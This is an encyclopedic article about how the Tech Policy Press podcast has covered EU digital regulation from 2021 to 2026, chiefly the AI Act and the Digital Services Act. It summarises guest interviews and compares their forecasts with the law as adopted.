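# The Sunday Show on the EU AI Act and European digital regulation

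## The podcast and the European laws it covers

The Tech Policy Press Podcast, formerly The Sunday Show, is an interview podcast about technology and democracy. Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit American outlet, publishes the show, and its chief executive and editor, Justin Hendrix, is the main host. Most episodes deal with the United States, but since 2021 the show has also followed the European Union's attempts to regulate digital technology, chiefly through the AI Act, which sets duties for artificial intelligence according to risk, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms.

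### The show

Episodes usually run between twenty minutes and an hour, with one guest or a small panel. In the early years Hendrix often put two unrelated interviews into one episode. Tech Policy Press describes the show on its home page, *The Podcast*, as weekly "(and sometimes more often)", and the yearly totals fit that. *Top 10 Tech Policy Press Podcasts of 2021* (Hendrix, 2021) counts 54 episodes in the first year, and *The Top 20 Tech Policy Press Podcasts of 2022* (Hendrix, 2022) counts almost 100 in the second. There were 86 in 2025. None of the ten most popular episodes of 2021 was about European law. The most popular episode in *Top 15 Most Listened Tech Policy Press Podcasts in 2025* (Hendrix, 2025) was an interview about the European Commission's fine on the social network X. It was the only one of the fifteen on European regulation.

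Tech Policy Press publishes lightly edited transcripts on its website, so a reader can check what a guest forecast against what happened.

The exact date of the name change is unclear. Hendrix (2021) called the weekly podcast *The Sunday Show* in April 2021, and an episode description from July 2023 still uses that title. By 21 September 2025, Tech Policy Press was calling it *The Tech Policy Press Podcast*.

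Hendrix conducted nearly all the interviews on European law until 2025, when Ramsha Jahangir took over most of them. Jahangir, a Pakistani journalist living in the Netherlands, appeared on the show in February 2024 as a Tech Policy Press fellow to talk about Pakistan's election. A year later Jahangir was associate editor and hosted a roundtable on the DSA, and by February 2026 was senior editor. The table below includes ten episodes on European law from those twelve months. Jahangir conducted seven, Hendrix two and contributing editor Dean Jackson one.

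### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes the law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, then each decide what changes they want. Negotiators from Parliament and Council meet behind closed doors, with the Commission taking part, until they agree on a common text. This stage is called the trilogue. Parliament and Council must both vote for the text for it to become law. Its duties usually take effect in stages, to give companies and authorities time to prepare.

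The AI Act took a little over three years to pass. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, and the trilogue ended with a political deal in December 2023. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its bans began to apply only in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models that August. Most of the rest was due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed changing that timetable for high-risk systems as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

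The AI Act and the DSA are regulations, a type of EU law that binds companies directly. A directive, by contrast, takes effect through laws that each member state has to pass.

### The AI Act

The AI Act is essentially a product-safety law. The EU has long regulated toys, elevators and medical devices this way. Legislators set general safety requirements, and standards bodies turn them into technical specifications. The manufacturer checks the product against these and puts a CE mark on it, and national inspectors can order a dangerous product off the market. The AI Act applies this method to software. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and to a lesser extent on the organization that uses it. The method suits some harms better than others, because engineers can measure whether an elevator cable holds but not how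 much bias in a hiring program is acceptable.

The AI Act imposes heavier or lighter duties depending on a system's purpose. It bans a short list of practices outright, including social scoring, manipulation that exploits a person's age or disability, and building face databases by scraping photographs from the internet. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding an abduction victim.

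Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems, the category below banned ones. Some are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are used in sensitive areas listed in the Act, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing, border control and the courts. For example, the provider of a program that ranks job applicants has to run a risk-management process, examine the training data for errors and bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design the program so that a person can oversee and overrule it. The provider then declares that the program conforms, enters it in an EU database and keeps monitoring it after the sale. For most systems in the listed areas, the provider assesses conformity itself, without an outside inspector.

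Under the Act's much lighter rule for customer-service chatbots, people must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. Similar transparency rules apply to deepfakes. The Act adds almost no requirements for spam filters, video games and most other software.

This scheme does not easily fit a model like the one behind ChatGPT, which has no single purpose by which to classify it. The final Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which negotiators fought over at length in 2023. Providers must document their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. It presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure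 of total computation. Providers of these models must also test them for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, supervises them, and following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance.

Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and fines for most other breaches can reach €15 million or 3%. The Act does not cover military and national-security uses.

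### The Digital Services Act

The DSA concerns what platforms do with the content their users post. The Commission proposed it in December 2020, and it has applied in full since February 2024. It regulates procedure and leaves other laws to define which content is illegal. A platform must let people report illegal content, give reasons when it removes a post or suspends an account, and let users contest the decision, including before independent dispute bodies. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, meaning risks to society, such as those to elections, fundamental rights or the protection of minors. They must then act on those risks, pay for an independent audit and give qualified researchers access to data. The Commission supervises how these largest services meet their additional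 duties and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, while national authorities oversee the rest.

### What the show aired in April 2021

The show took up the AI Act within days of the Commission's proposal, when Hendrix interviewed Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. The transcript, *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Hendrix, 2021), appeared on 22 April. The audio followed on Sunday 25 April as the first half of the episode *AI & Regulation; Disinformation in the 2020 Election* (Metacast, 2021). No European official, lawmaker or campaigner took part, and much of the interview was about the US Federal Trade Commission.

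Calo's main observation was that the Commission had put digital harms in its top category, the practices it proposed to ban. The bans covered the manipulation of vulnerable people, indiscriminate surveillance and social scoring, while physical dangers appeared a step lower, among the high-risk systems. Calo contrasted this with American law, which treats a case very differently depending on whether "bones or bits are on the line", so that a company can hardly escape liability for physical injury but often escapes it for digital harm. Calo's reading of the bans still holds, because the practices that legislators later added, such as the scraping of faces, are of the same type.

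Other remarks show how new the document was. Calo said that systems below the high-risk category also faced requirements on risk assessment and record-keeping, but in both the proposal and the final Act those requirements apply to high-risk systems. Calo also expected member states to enact the rules themselves, some less aggressively than others, and so shield their own agencies. Member states do enact their own rules under a directive, but the AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly. Its application could still be uneven, because national governments appoint most of its enforcers.

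Calo thought the proposal left room for governments to use AI and was aimed mainly at "the Googles and the Facebooks". That was partly right, since the Act excludes military uses and keeps exceptions for the police. But its high-risk list includes many things that mostly governments do, such as deciding on asylum claims and welfare benefits.

Hendrix also raised press reports that the law would stifle European start-ups. Calo was "very skeptical" of the general claim, since companies gain from knowing the rules before they invest. Calo found it more plausible that newcomers would struggle to comply because they lack the money and expertise of Google and Microsoft. Some American bills address this by imposing duties only on companies that reach a certain size, but Calo had not yet checked whether the Commission had done the same. The DSA does so with a threshold of 45 million users. The AI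 Act mostly applies regardless of size, though it gives small firms simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines.

Neither speaker mentioned general-purpose models. The proposal had no rules for them, and ChatGPT would not be released for another nineteen months. Hendrix guessed that the law would need "a couple of years" to pass, but it took about three.

### The episodes

The podcast then covered European law less. No Tech Policy Press episode title mentions it between May and early December 2021. On the Sunday after Parliament approved the DSA in July 2022, the episode was about online expression in India. Coverage picked up in 2023, beginning in March with an interview with the German Green lawmaker Tobias Bacherle that touched on the DSA and encryption.

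More surprisingly, no episode between January and August 2024, the months in which the AI Act became law, took it as its subject. The show previewed *Murthy v. Missouri*, a US Supreme Court case about government pressure on social media companies, four days after Parliament's vote. It covered the US Senate's plans for AI five days after the Council's vote. The closest it came to an episode on the new law was on 21 July, when two leaders of the Future of Privacy Forum discussed possible conflicts between the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, among other topics. Listeners who wanted to know what was in the Act had to go back to an interview Hendrix recorded in December 2023, when there was a political deal but no final text.

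The table lists the episodes from April 2021 to February 2026 in which European digital regulation was a main subject or a substantial part of the conversation. Affiliations are those at the time of each episode. One episode is about the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law on the market power of the largest platforms.

| Date | Title | Interviewer | Guest and affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Apr 2021 | AI & Regulation; Disinformation in the 2020 Election (first part) | Hendrix | Ryan Calo, University of Washington |
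| 17 Mar 2023 | A Conversation with Tobias Bacherle | Hendrix | Tobias Bacherle, German Bundestag (Greens) |
| 4 Jun 2023 | A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting with Mark Scott | Hendrix | Mark Scott, Politico |
| 25 Jun 2023 | Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence | Hendrix | Michael Veale, University College London; Robert Gorwa, Berlin Social Science Center |
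| 10 Sep 2023 | Assessing the Problem of Disinformation (second part) | Hendrix | Kirsty Park, European Digital Media Observatory Ireland; Stephan Mündges, TU Dortmund University |
| 1 Oct 2023 | The EU AI Act Enters Final Negotiations | Hendrix | Connor Dunlop, Ada Lovelace Institute |
| 8 Oct 2023 | Digital Empires: A Conversation with Anu Bradford | Hendrix | Anu Bradford, Columbia Law School |
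| 10 Dec 2023 | Europe Advances Its AI Act | Hendrix | Luca Bertuzzi, Euractiv |
| 24 Dec 2023 | An FDA for AI? | Hendrix | Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, authors of an Ada Lovelace Institute report |
| 21 Jul 2024 | The Future of Privacy in the Age of AI | Hendrix | Jules Polonetsky and Anne J. Flanagan, Future of Privacy Forum |
| 27 Oct 2024 | Unpacking the Principles of the Digital Services Act with Martin Husovec | Hendrix | Martin Husovec, London School of Economics |
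| 23 Feb 2025 | Evaluating the First Systemic Risk and Audit Reports Under the Digital Services Act | Jahangir | Hillary Ross, Global Network Initiative; Magdalena Jozwiak, DSA Observatory; Svea Windwehr, Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| 9 Mar 2025 | Assessing Europe's Digital Markets Act One Year In | Jackson | Alissa Cooper, Knight-Georgetown Institute; Anu Bradford, Columbia Law School; Haeyoon Kim, Korea Economic Institute; Gunn Jiravuttipong, Berkeley Law School |
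| 8 Apr 2025 | What We Don't Know About DSA Enforcement | Jahangir | Jacob van de Kerkhof, Utrecht University; Matteo Fabbri, IMT School for Advanced Studies, Lucca |
| 15 Jun 2025 | Addressing Questions Over Europe's AI Act, Digital Sovereignty, and More | Jahangir | Kai Zenner, office of Axel Voss, Member of the European Parliament |
| 13 Jul 2025 | How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike | Jahangir | Luca Bertuzzi, MLex |
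| 8 Oct 2025 | What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act … Dispute Settlements? | Jahangir | Thomas Hughes, Appeals Centre Europe; Paddy Leerssen, University of Amsterdam and DSA Observatory |
| 9 Nov 2025 | Why Independent Researchers Need Better Access to Platform Data | Hendrix | Peter Chapman, Knight-Georgetown Institute; Brandi Geurkink, Coalition for Independent Technology Research; LK Seiling, Weizenbaum Institute |
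| 23 Nov 2025 | What Is Europe Trying to Achieve With Its Omnibus and Sovereignty Push? | Jahangir | Leevi Saari, AI Now Institute; Julia Smakman, Ada Lovelace Institute |
| 7 Dec 2025 | Unpacking the Politics of the EU's €120M Fine of Musk's X | Hendrix | Joris van Hoboken, University of Amsterdam and DSA Observatory |
| 15 Feb 2026 | The Digital Services Act is a Lightning Rod for Debate | Jahangir | John Albert, Paddy Leerssen and Magdalena Jozwiak, DSA Observatory |

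Later in 2026 the show covered Europe again. Tech Policy Press released "Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box" shortly before the Commission was due to present a package on technological sovereignty on 3 June, and then released the 47-minute episode "Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?"

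## The 2023 negotiations and the final law

After the release of ChatGPT, general-purpose models became the hardest issue in the 2023 negotiations. The Commission's proposal had left them out. Guests on the show mostly called them foundation models.

Generative AI also dominated a diplomatic meeting. On 4 June 2023 Hendrix interviewed Mark Scott, Politico's chief technology correspondent, who had just returned from Luleå in northern Sweden, where senior American officials had met European commissioners as the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. In *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting* (Hendrix, 2023), Scott described two separate efforts on AI. Officials had spent about two years working on shared terms and measurements, with little public attention. The second effort began after ChatGPT came out, when politicians wanted the public to see them doing something. Over lunch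 Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's digital chief, handed US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo a two-page note on a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI. They hoped to present a joint version to the G7 that autumn.

Scott doubted that the two sides could agree on much "beyond platitudes". Congress was too divided to pass an AI law, and the White House was letting industry lead. Scott saw commercial interests behind both positions, because the companies that had invested most in AI were American, while Europe had few such companies and feared that American firms would control another market. The G7 did publish a voluntary code for AI developers on 30 October 2023, but the binding rules came from the trilogue.

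### Connor Dunlop's five proposals

Connor Dunlop was European public policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London and Brussels that studies how AI and data affect people. The interview, *The EU AI Act Enters Final Negotiations* (Hendrix, 2023), came out on 1 October, the day before a new round of trilogue talks. It followed the five recommendations in the institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), a briefing for the negotiators.

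Dunlop started from a flaw in the original proposal. The Commission had expected to regulate models like GPT indirectly, by requiring any company that used one for a high-risk purpose to comply with the Act. Such companies often can't comply. For example, a start-up that uses another firm's model in a program for ranking job applicants has to check the training data for bias, but it may have no access to the data or the model itself. A change to the model can also suddenly break a product built on it. The institute argued that the Council's draft would have made this worse, because it seemed to let the model's developer escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer.

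Dunlop therefore wanted the law to divide the duties between the developer and the companies downstream, and the final law does. *Article 53*, on the European Commission's website, requires developers to give those companies enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. The article has no disclaimer clause. But it protects trade secrets, so the start-up may still never see the data and has to rely on the developer's documentation.

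**A central AI office.** The original draft left enforcement to national regulators, with a board of experts from the member states at the center. Dunlop said the same approach had caused problems under the General Data Protection Regulation, and that smaller countries worried about lacking the expertise. A central office could build up knowledge, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done, and watch for new risks on behalf of every member state. Dunlop suggested funding it with fees on developers above some threshold. The European Medicines Agency gets 80% of its funding from the companies it regulates, according to the briefing, and the largest platforms pay for their own supervision under the DSA. The institute thought the office should have far more money than Britain's aviation regulator, which has £140 million and over 1,000 staff.

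The AI Office exists, but the Act imposes no such fee, and the office oversees less than Dunlop wanted. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha explains in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the office monitors general-purpose models with help from a panel of independent scientists, while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act. For high-risk systems, the Act therefore largely kept the arrangement that Dunlop had criticized.

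**Duties for foundation models.** Dunlop said that developers admit they don't fully understand how their models work, and that when many products depend on one model, a single fault can spread to all of them. The briefing compared foundation models to the riskiest class of medical devices and proposed similar caution. Developers would notify a regulator when they began a large training run, submit to an outside audit before release, and then release the model in stages so that the regulator could stop the rollout if serious problems appeared.

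Only a version of the notification duty became law. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. They must also test these models, but they need no outside audit or approval before release.

Hendrix brought up *Time* magazine's reporting that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the Act, and the company's worry that the law would class GPT as high-risk. Dunlop had some sympathy with that worry, since the danger depends partly on where people use the model. Separate duties for developers seemed a better fit than the high-risk label, and the legislators chose that approach.

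Dunlop called open models, which anyone can download and adapt, "one of the thorniest questions" of the trilogue. Some wanted to exempt them because people had long thought of open-source software as a non-commercial, often scientific effort. Dunlop answered that foundation models take so much data, computing power and talent that large companies build most of them, including the ones they call open. Meta had a strong commercial interest in giving away its Llama 2 model, just as Google had gained a platform for other people's apps by giving away Android. If the law exempted Llama, products built on it would face weaker safety rules than products built on a closed model, and small firms would have to do the work that Meta had avoided.

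Dunlop did not consider the matter settled, because cheaper training methods might let smaller groups build such models, and the AI Office could then exempt those that served the public. The Act instead exempts open models by default from two of the four main duties in Article 53, the technical file for regulators and the information for downstream companies, unless the model poses systemic risk. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), the extra duties for systemic-risk models also apply to open ones. Dunlop therefore got the desired result for the most powerful open models. The original gap remains for smaller ones, because a start-up can download the model but has no right under Article 53 to the documents that describe it.

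**Audits, researcher access and benchmarks.** Dunlop argued that one check before release is not enough, because models behave in unexpected ways once people use them. The briefing's example was Volkswagen, whose cars passed emissions tests that the company had rigged. Dunlop wanted independent researchers to have access to models, as they do to platform data under the DSA, because they look for different faults than a company's own testers. Good tests were also scarce, as the AI labs complained. An EU benchmarking institute could develop them, drawing on the national bodies that already set measurement standards in other industries. It would also bring independent expertise into the writing of technical standards, where Dunlop saw too many industry voices.

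This proposal fared worst. The Act gives outside researchers no right of access like the one in the DSA, and it lacks the legal protection for good-faith model testing that the briefing had proposed. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks, with help from measurement bodies, but does not set up an institute.

Under the Commission's proposal, any system used in a listed area such as education or the courts counted as high-risk. Parliament and the Council each wanted to exempt some of these systems. One version would have exempted systems whose role in a decision was "purely accessory", and another those that posed no significant risk. Dunlop objected that developers would be deciding whether their own systems were exempt, and argued that it was safer to include every system in the listed areas at first and let a well-resourced regulator decide later which uses were harmless.

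The negotiators decided otherwise within two days of the episode. *Regulatory Outlook*, a newsletter from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that the talks of 2 and 3 October produced agreement on how to classify high-risk systems, and that the firm understood this would include an exemption of this kind. *Article 6*, as the European Commission publishes it, lets a provider decide that its system poses no significant risk because, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that puts CVs into a standard format might qualify, but one that profiles applicants never can. The provider must document its reasoning, register the system and show the assessment to authorities on request, but it still makes the first judgment itself, which Dunlop wanted to prevent.

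**Redress for affected people.** The original proposal set duties for the companies that make and use AI. It gave no rights to the people affected by AI, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) notes. Dunlop wanted the law to define "affected persons" and let them complain to a regulator and demand an explanation of a decision. Dunlop also liked the idea of a permanent citizens' assembly to advise the AI Office.

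The final law includes most of the rights, but not the definition or the citizens' assembly. Anyone can complain to a national authority, and under Article 86 a person significantly harmed by a high-risk system's output can ask the organization that used the system to explain the system's role. Public bodies and some private ones, such as banks that score borrowers, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. Dunlop had counted on a separate AI Liability Directive to help people claim damages, but the Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025.

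### Luca Bertuzzi on the December deal

The negotiators reached a deal late on Friday 8 December 2023. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, said in *The European AI Act is here!* (2023) that the talks had lasted 37 hours. The next day, Hendrix interviewed Luca Bertuzzi, technology editor at the news site Euractiv, for *Europe Advances Its AI Act* (Hendrix, 2023). There was no final text yet, so Bertuzzi had worked from drafts and from exhausted sources, some of whom could not remember what they had agreed twelve hours earlier. He warned that details could change.

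Parliament had wanted strict rules for foundation models, and the French and German governments had resisted them. The compromise had two tiers, with basic duties for all models and extra ones for models with systemic risk. Bertuzzi traced the resistance to Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two start-ups that hoped to compete with the American companies. Earlier that week, ministers from both countries had called the text immature and asked the negotiators not to rush. Bertuzzi took this as the language governments use when they want to stop a law. The resistance also fits Scott's explanation from June that European governments became warier of regulation once their own companies had something to lose.

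Hendrix asked how much influence industry had had. Bertuzzi said that Big Tech's reputation in Brussels was so bad that its opposition to a measure tended to unite politicians in favor of it. He added that "the bigger lobbyists in Brussels are not companies, they are national governments." Mistral had shaped France's position, and one of its co-founders was a former French state secretary with direct access to President Emmanuel Macron. Bertuzzi called this "the most powerful lobbying you can have".

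The claim stretches the word, because governments, unlike lobbyists, vote on EU laws in the Council. In the Mistral case, a company lobbied through a government, with only partial success. In November France, Germany and Italy had proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, but the final Act puts binding duties on all of them. Still, the basic tier of duties is light, and the exemption for open models suited Mistral, which had released its first model under an open license.

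Bertuzzi correctly expected that France and Germany might still speak out against the deal but would not vote against it. Some large member states resisted until the last days before ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, according to a Euractiv report reproduced on cur.at. EMEA Tribune's *EU countries greenlight landmark new AI laws* names France and Germany among the countries that raised concerns. The Ada Lovelace Institute had lost several of its arguments but urged lawmakers to pass the Act, warning that delay would help the biggest AI companies. Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Council approved it unanimously in May, according to Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

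#### Bans and police exemptions

The police provisions are better evidence for Bertuzzi's claim about governments. Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition at work, in schools, in policing and at borders. Member states refused to restrict their police, and the final ban covers only workplaces and schools, with an exception for medical and safety uses such as keeping a driver awake. Bertuzzi also reported a ban on using biometric data to sort people by race, religion or political opinion. Article 5 includes this ban but exempts the categorizing of biometric data in law enforcement. The ban on predicting who will commit a crime is narrower than it sounded in the interview, since it applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits.

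Bertuzzi expected narrow exceptions for live facial recognition, including the search for suspects in very serious crimes. The adopted text allows police to use it to look for suspects in listed offenses that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand, though in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

Bertuzzi pointed out that if the strict rules covered only live use, police could avoid them by waiting a minute and running the software on the recording. Bertuzzi expected similar conditions to apply to live and recorded use, but had not yet seen the text. The Act partly closes this loophole by counting short delays as "real-time". It does not ban searches of older footage but classes them as high-risk, and police can request authorization up to 48 hours after starting a search.

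The final law kept two other concessions to the police. Bertuzzi described a rule requiring at least two people to review a high-risk system's output before a decision that seriously affects someone's life, with an opt-out for law enforcement. The adopted Article 14 keeps the opt-out but applies the rule only to biometric identification, so it protects fewer people than the interview suggested. Police and migration agencies also register most of their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database.

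EU treaties already leave national security to member states, but Bertuzzi considered the Act's national security exemption broader because it also covers military contractors. Writing the exemption into the law also meant that national courts could apply it with less scrutiny from the EU's Court of Justice.

#### Fines and dates

The table compares the figures from the interview with those in the original 2024 Act. The adopted fines are from The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.99-101*, and the dates are from European Sources Online and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*.

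| Detail | Interview, December 2023 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for banned practices | €35 million or 6.5% of worldwide turnover | €35 million or 7% |
| Fine for breaching high-risk duties | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |
| Fine for the least serious breaches | €500,000 or 1.5% | €7.5 million or 1%, for false or misleading information |
| Publication | Spring 2024 | 12 July 2024 |
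| Bans apply | Possibly six months after entry into force | 2 February 2025, six months after |
| Most other rules apply | Two years after entry into force, in 2026 | 2 August 2026, two years after |

The higher top rate matters most to the largest companies. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the extra half a percentage point raises the maximum fine by €500 million. The fixed sums are also part of the ceiling, and an authority can impose less, although Bertuzzi described them as minimum fines. The interview did not cover fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's online edition, caps these fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission imposes them itself.

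The law was published a few weeks later than expected, but the intervals Bertuzzi gave were correct. A July 2026 amendment has since postponed many of the high-risk rules to December 2027.

### Open models again, April 2024

Dunlop returned on 24 December 2023 with Merlin Stein, who co-wrote an Ada Lovelace Institute report on what AI regulators could learn from the FDA.

On 14 April 2024, between the two votes that adopted the Act, the show released an episode with two interviews, *The Societal Impacts of Foundation Models, and Access to Data for Researchers* (Hendrix, 2024). The episode page has no transcript, only a note that one is "forthcoming", so it confirms little beyond the guests and their topics. In the second interview, Scott discussed another meeting of the Trade and Technology Council and researchers' access to social media data. Scott had interviewed more than 50 regulators,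 researchers and platform executives about that access. After the Luleå meeting, Scott had hoped the White House would announce a voluntary American version of the DSA's access rules by December 2023.

In the first interview, Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate at Princeton, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models discussed *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper they had written with others. The paper proposes judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or existing tools such as web search. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, it finds too little research to tell how large that risk is. Given the same uncertainty, Dunlop had favored the cautious approach of applying the rules to open models first and exempting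 the beneficial ones later.

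## Putting the AI Act into effect, 2025 to 2026

The show returned to the AI Act in June 2025, seven weeks before the rules for general-purpose models were due to apply. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, industry and the US government were pressing for changes, and the Commission was reportedly considering a delay.

### Kai Zenner on delay

Kai Zenner is head of office and digital policy adviser to Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament. In *Addressing Questions Over Europe's AI Act, Digital Sovereignty, and More* (Jahangir, 2025), Zenner said the timetable had been too ambitious from the start. Member states had to set up authorities, the Commission had to staff the AI Office, companies had to build risk-management systems, and standards bodies had to write the standards, all within a year or two. Voss's group and the liberals had raised this concern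 during the negotiations, but others had dismissed it.

Zenner therefore supported a short delay, limited to the parts that weren't ready. A strong majority had voted for the Act, and Zenner saw no reason to reopen its political choices. A badly explained delay could also suggest that the EU no longer believed in its own law. Zenner wanted the Commission to stop blaming member states and companies and admit that the AI Office lacked capacity too. The Commission could, for example, ask for six more months and say how it would use them. But Zenner saw little leadership on the issue, and said some in the Commission even wanted to make enforcement of the Act part of the tariff negotiations with the Trump administration.

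Zenner thought poor coordination was a bigger problem than a lack of staff. A deepfake can fall under the AI Act, the DSA and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) at once, but a different unit handles each law, and the units rarely work together. He and several co-authors had just published a paper proposing an independent digital enforcement agency that would take over the Commission's powers. This went further than the central office Connor Dunlop had wanted in 2023. He gave BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, as an example, but the agency would have to be much stronger, because BEREC mainly advises and cannot fine companies. If governments rejected the idea, a forum like the one British digital regulators use could at least bring the enforcers together.

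The agency's independence would also have made it harder to trade enforcement for lower tariffs, since the Commission both negotiates trade deals and polices AI models. The EU has not created such an agency.

Zenner also worried that if the Commission deregulated by cutting each digital law separately, companies would face as many contradictions as before. "The result is the same. It's a mess," he said. The Commission had drafted the laws separately too, and when the Greens and Voss's group tried to add environmental goals to the AI Act, it told them this was not its topic. The paper instead proposed applying six principles, including sustainability and interoperability, across all digital laws.

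### Luca Bertuzzi on the Code of Practice

Four weeks later Luca Bertuzzi, by then senior AI correspondent at the news service MLex, discussed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Commission had just published it, more than two months late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

In *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025), Bertuzzi said the Code would set the benchmark for compliance even though it was voluntary. The Act states duties in general terms, and the Code spells out how to meet them. A company that refuses to sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are good enough. Bertuzzi also thought the Code could influence what companies do outside Europe, because changing a model for one market is much harder than changing an application.

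A later document, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), supports this view of the Code. It covers only the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It interprets that commitment as lawyers interpret a statute, by its wording, context and purpose, and gives companies a detailed checklist. Few companies would need such guidance if the Code were optional in practice.

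#### What companies gained by signing

The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi said they would also benefit because the Commission needed their support. Over the previous year, officials in Brussels had gone from boasting about EU regulation to worrying that the rules were holding Europe back. If the big AI companies signed, the Commission could say the Act was compatible with innovation.

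In private meetings the Commission therefore suggested a grace period for companies that signed, and acknowledged this only after press reports. Signatories would be on what Bertuzzi called the "good guys list", while other companies would be targets for enforcement. The Commission's enforcement powers would not begin until August 2026, but Bertuzzi thought it could start requesting information in September 2025, build a case and open a full investigation as soon as the powers took effect. He was unsure that it would do so, because it had not enforced its platform laws very vigorously.

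The Act has a separate grace period that gives developers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance, whether or not they signed. It was less clear whether this extra time still applied after a major update to a model.

#### The missing documents

Companies had to decide whether to sign before they had seen two other documents, one of which was guidelines on what counts as a general-purpose model and when a company that adapts someone else's model becomes responsible for a new one. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, but thousands might adapt them.

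The other was a template for the public summary of training data. Bertuzzi thought it might matter more than the Code, because copyright holders struggle to prove that a developer used their work. A summary could give them evidence for lawsuits, including in the United States, and draw the attention of data protection authorities. He suspected that the Commission might release the template in mid-August, when everyone was on holiday.

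In fact the Commission published both in July, before the rules took effect. Under the guidelines, a company that adapts a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most companies that fine-tune a model for their own purposes use far less than that.

#### Vacancies and late standards

The AI Office had been looking for a manager for its AI safety unit for almost a year and had no lead scientist either. Almost no member state was ready to appoint its national authorities by the August deadline. Bertuzzi blamed both Parliament, which had pushed for tight deadlines, and the Commission, which was used to the slower pace of competition cases.

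The proposed delay to the high-risk rules was mainly about the time needed to write standards. The Act allowed two years, while a good standard can take four. Companies and civil society groups do the work voluntarily and have to reach consensus, so nobody can order them to finish. Bertuzzi thought the most likely result was a pause of around one year. He also thought the extra year might bring them no closer to agreement, because negotiators with large commercial interests at stake often need a deadline before they will compromise.

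#### Who signed

Bertuzzi found nobody who was really happy with the Code. AI companies complained most, copyright holders were dissatisfied, and civil society groups were mildly pleased. Jahangir pointed out that some members of Parliament had objected to late changes that weakened public transparency and risk assessment.

Since the Code was voluntary, Bertuzzi thought companies might be able to sign only parts of it. This could spare the Commission embarrassment if few companies wanted to sign the whole Code. But every major developer might reject the same part, such as the copyright measures, which would make that part meaningless.

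Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta was the notable exception among the leading Western labs, according to Bertuzzi's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

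### The Digital Omnibus

Bertuzzi had expected the Commission to present options for a delay in September 2025 and ministers to approve one in October. Instead, the Commission included the delay in a much larger package, the Digital Omnibus, which it published on 19 November. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains that the package covered AI, cybersecurity and data. The high-risk rules would start once standards and other support were available, but no more than 16 months later than planned.

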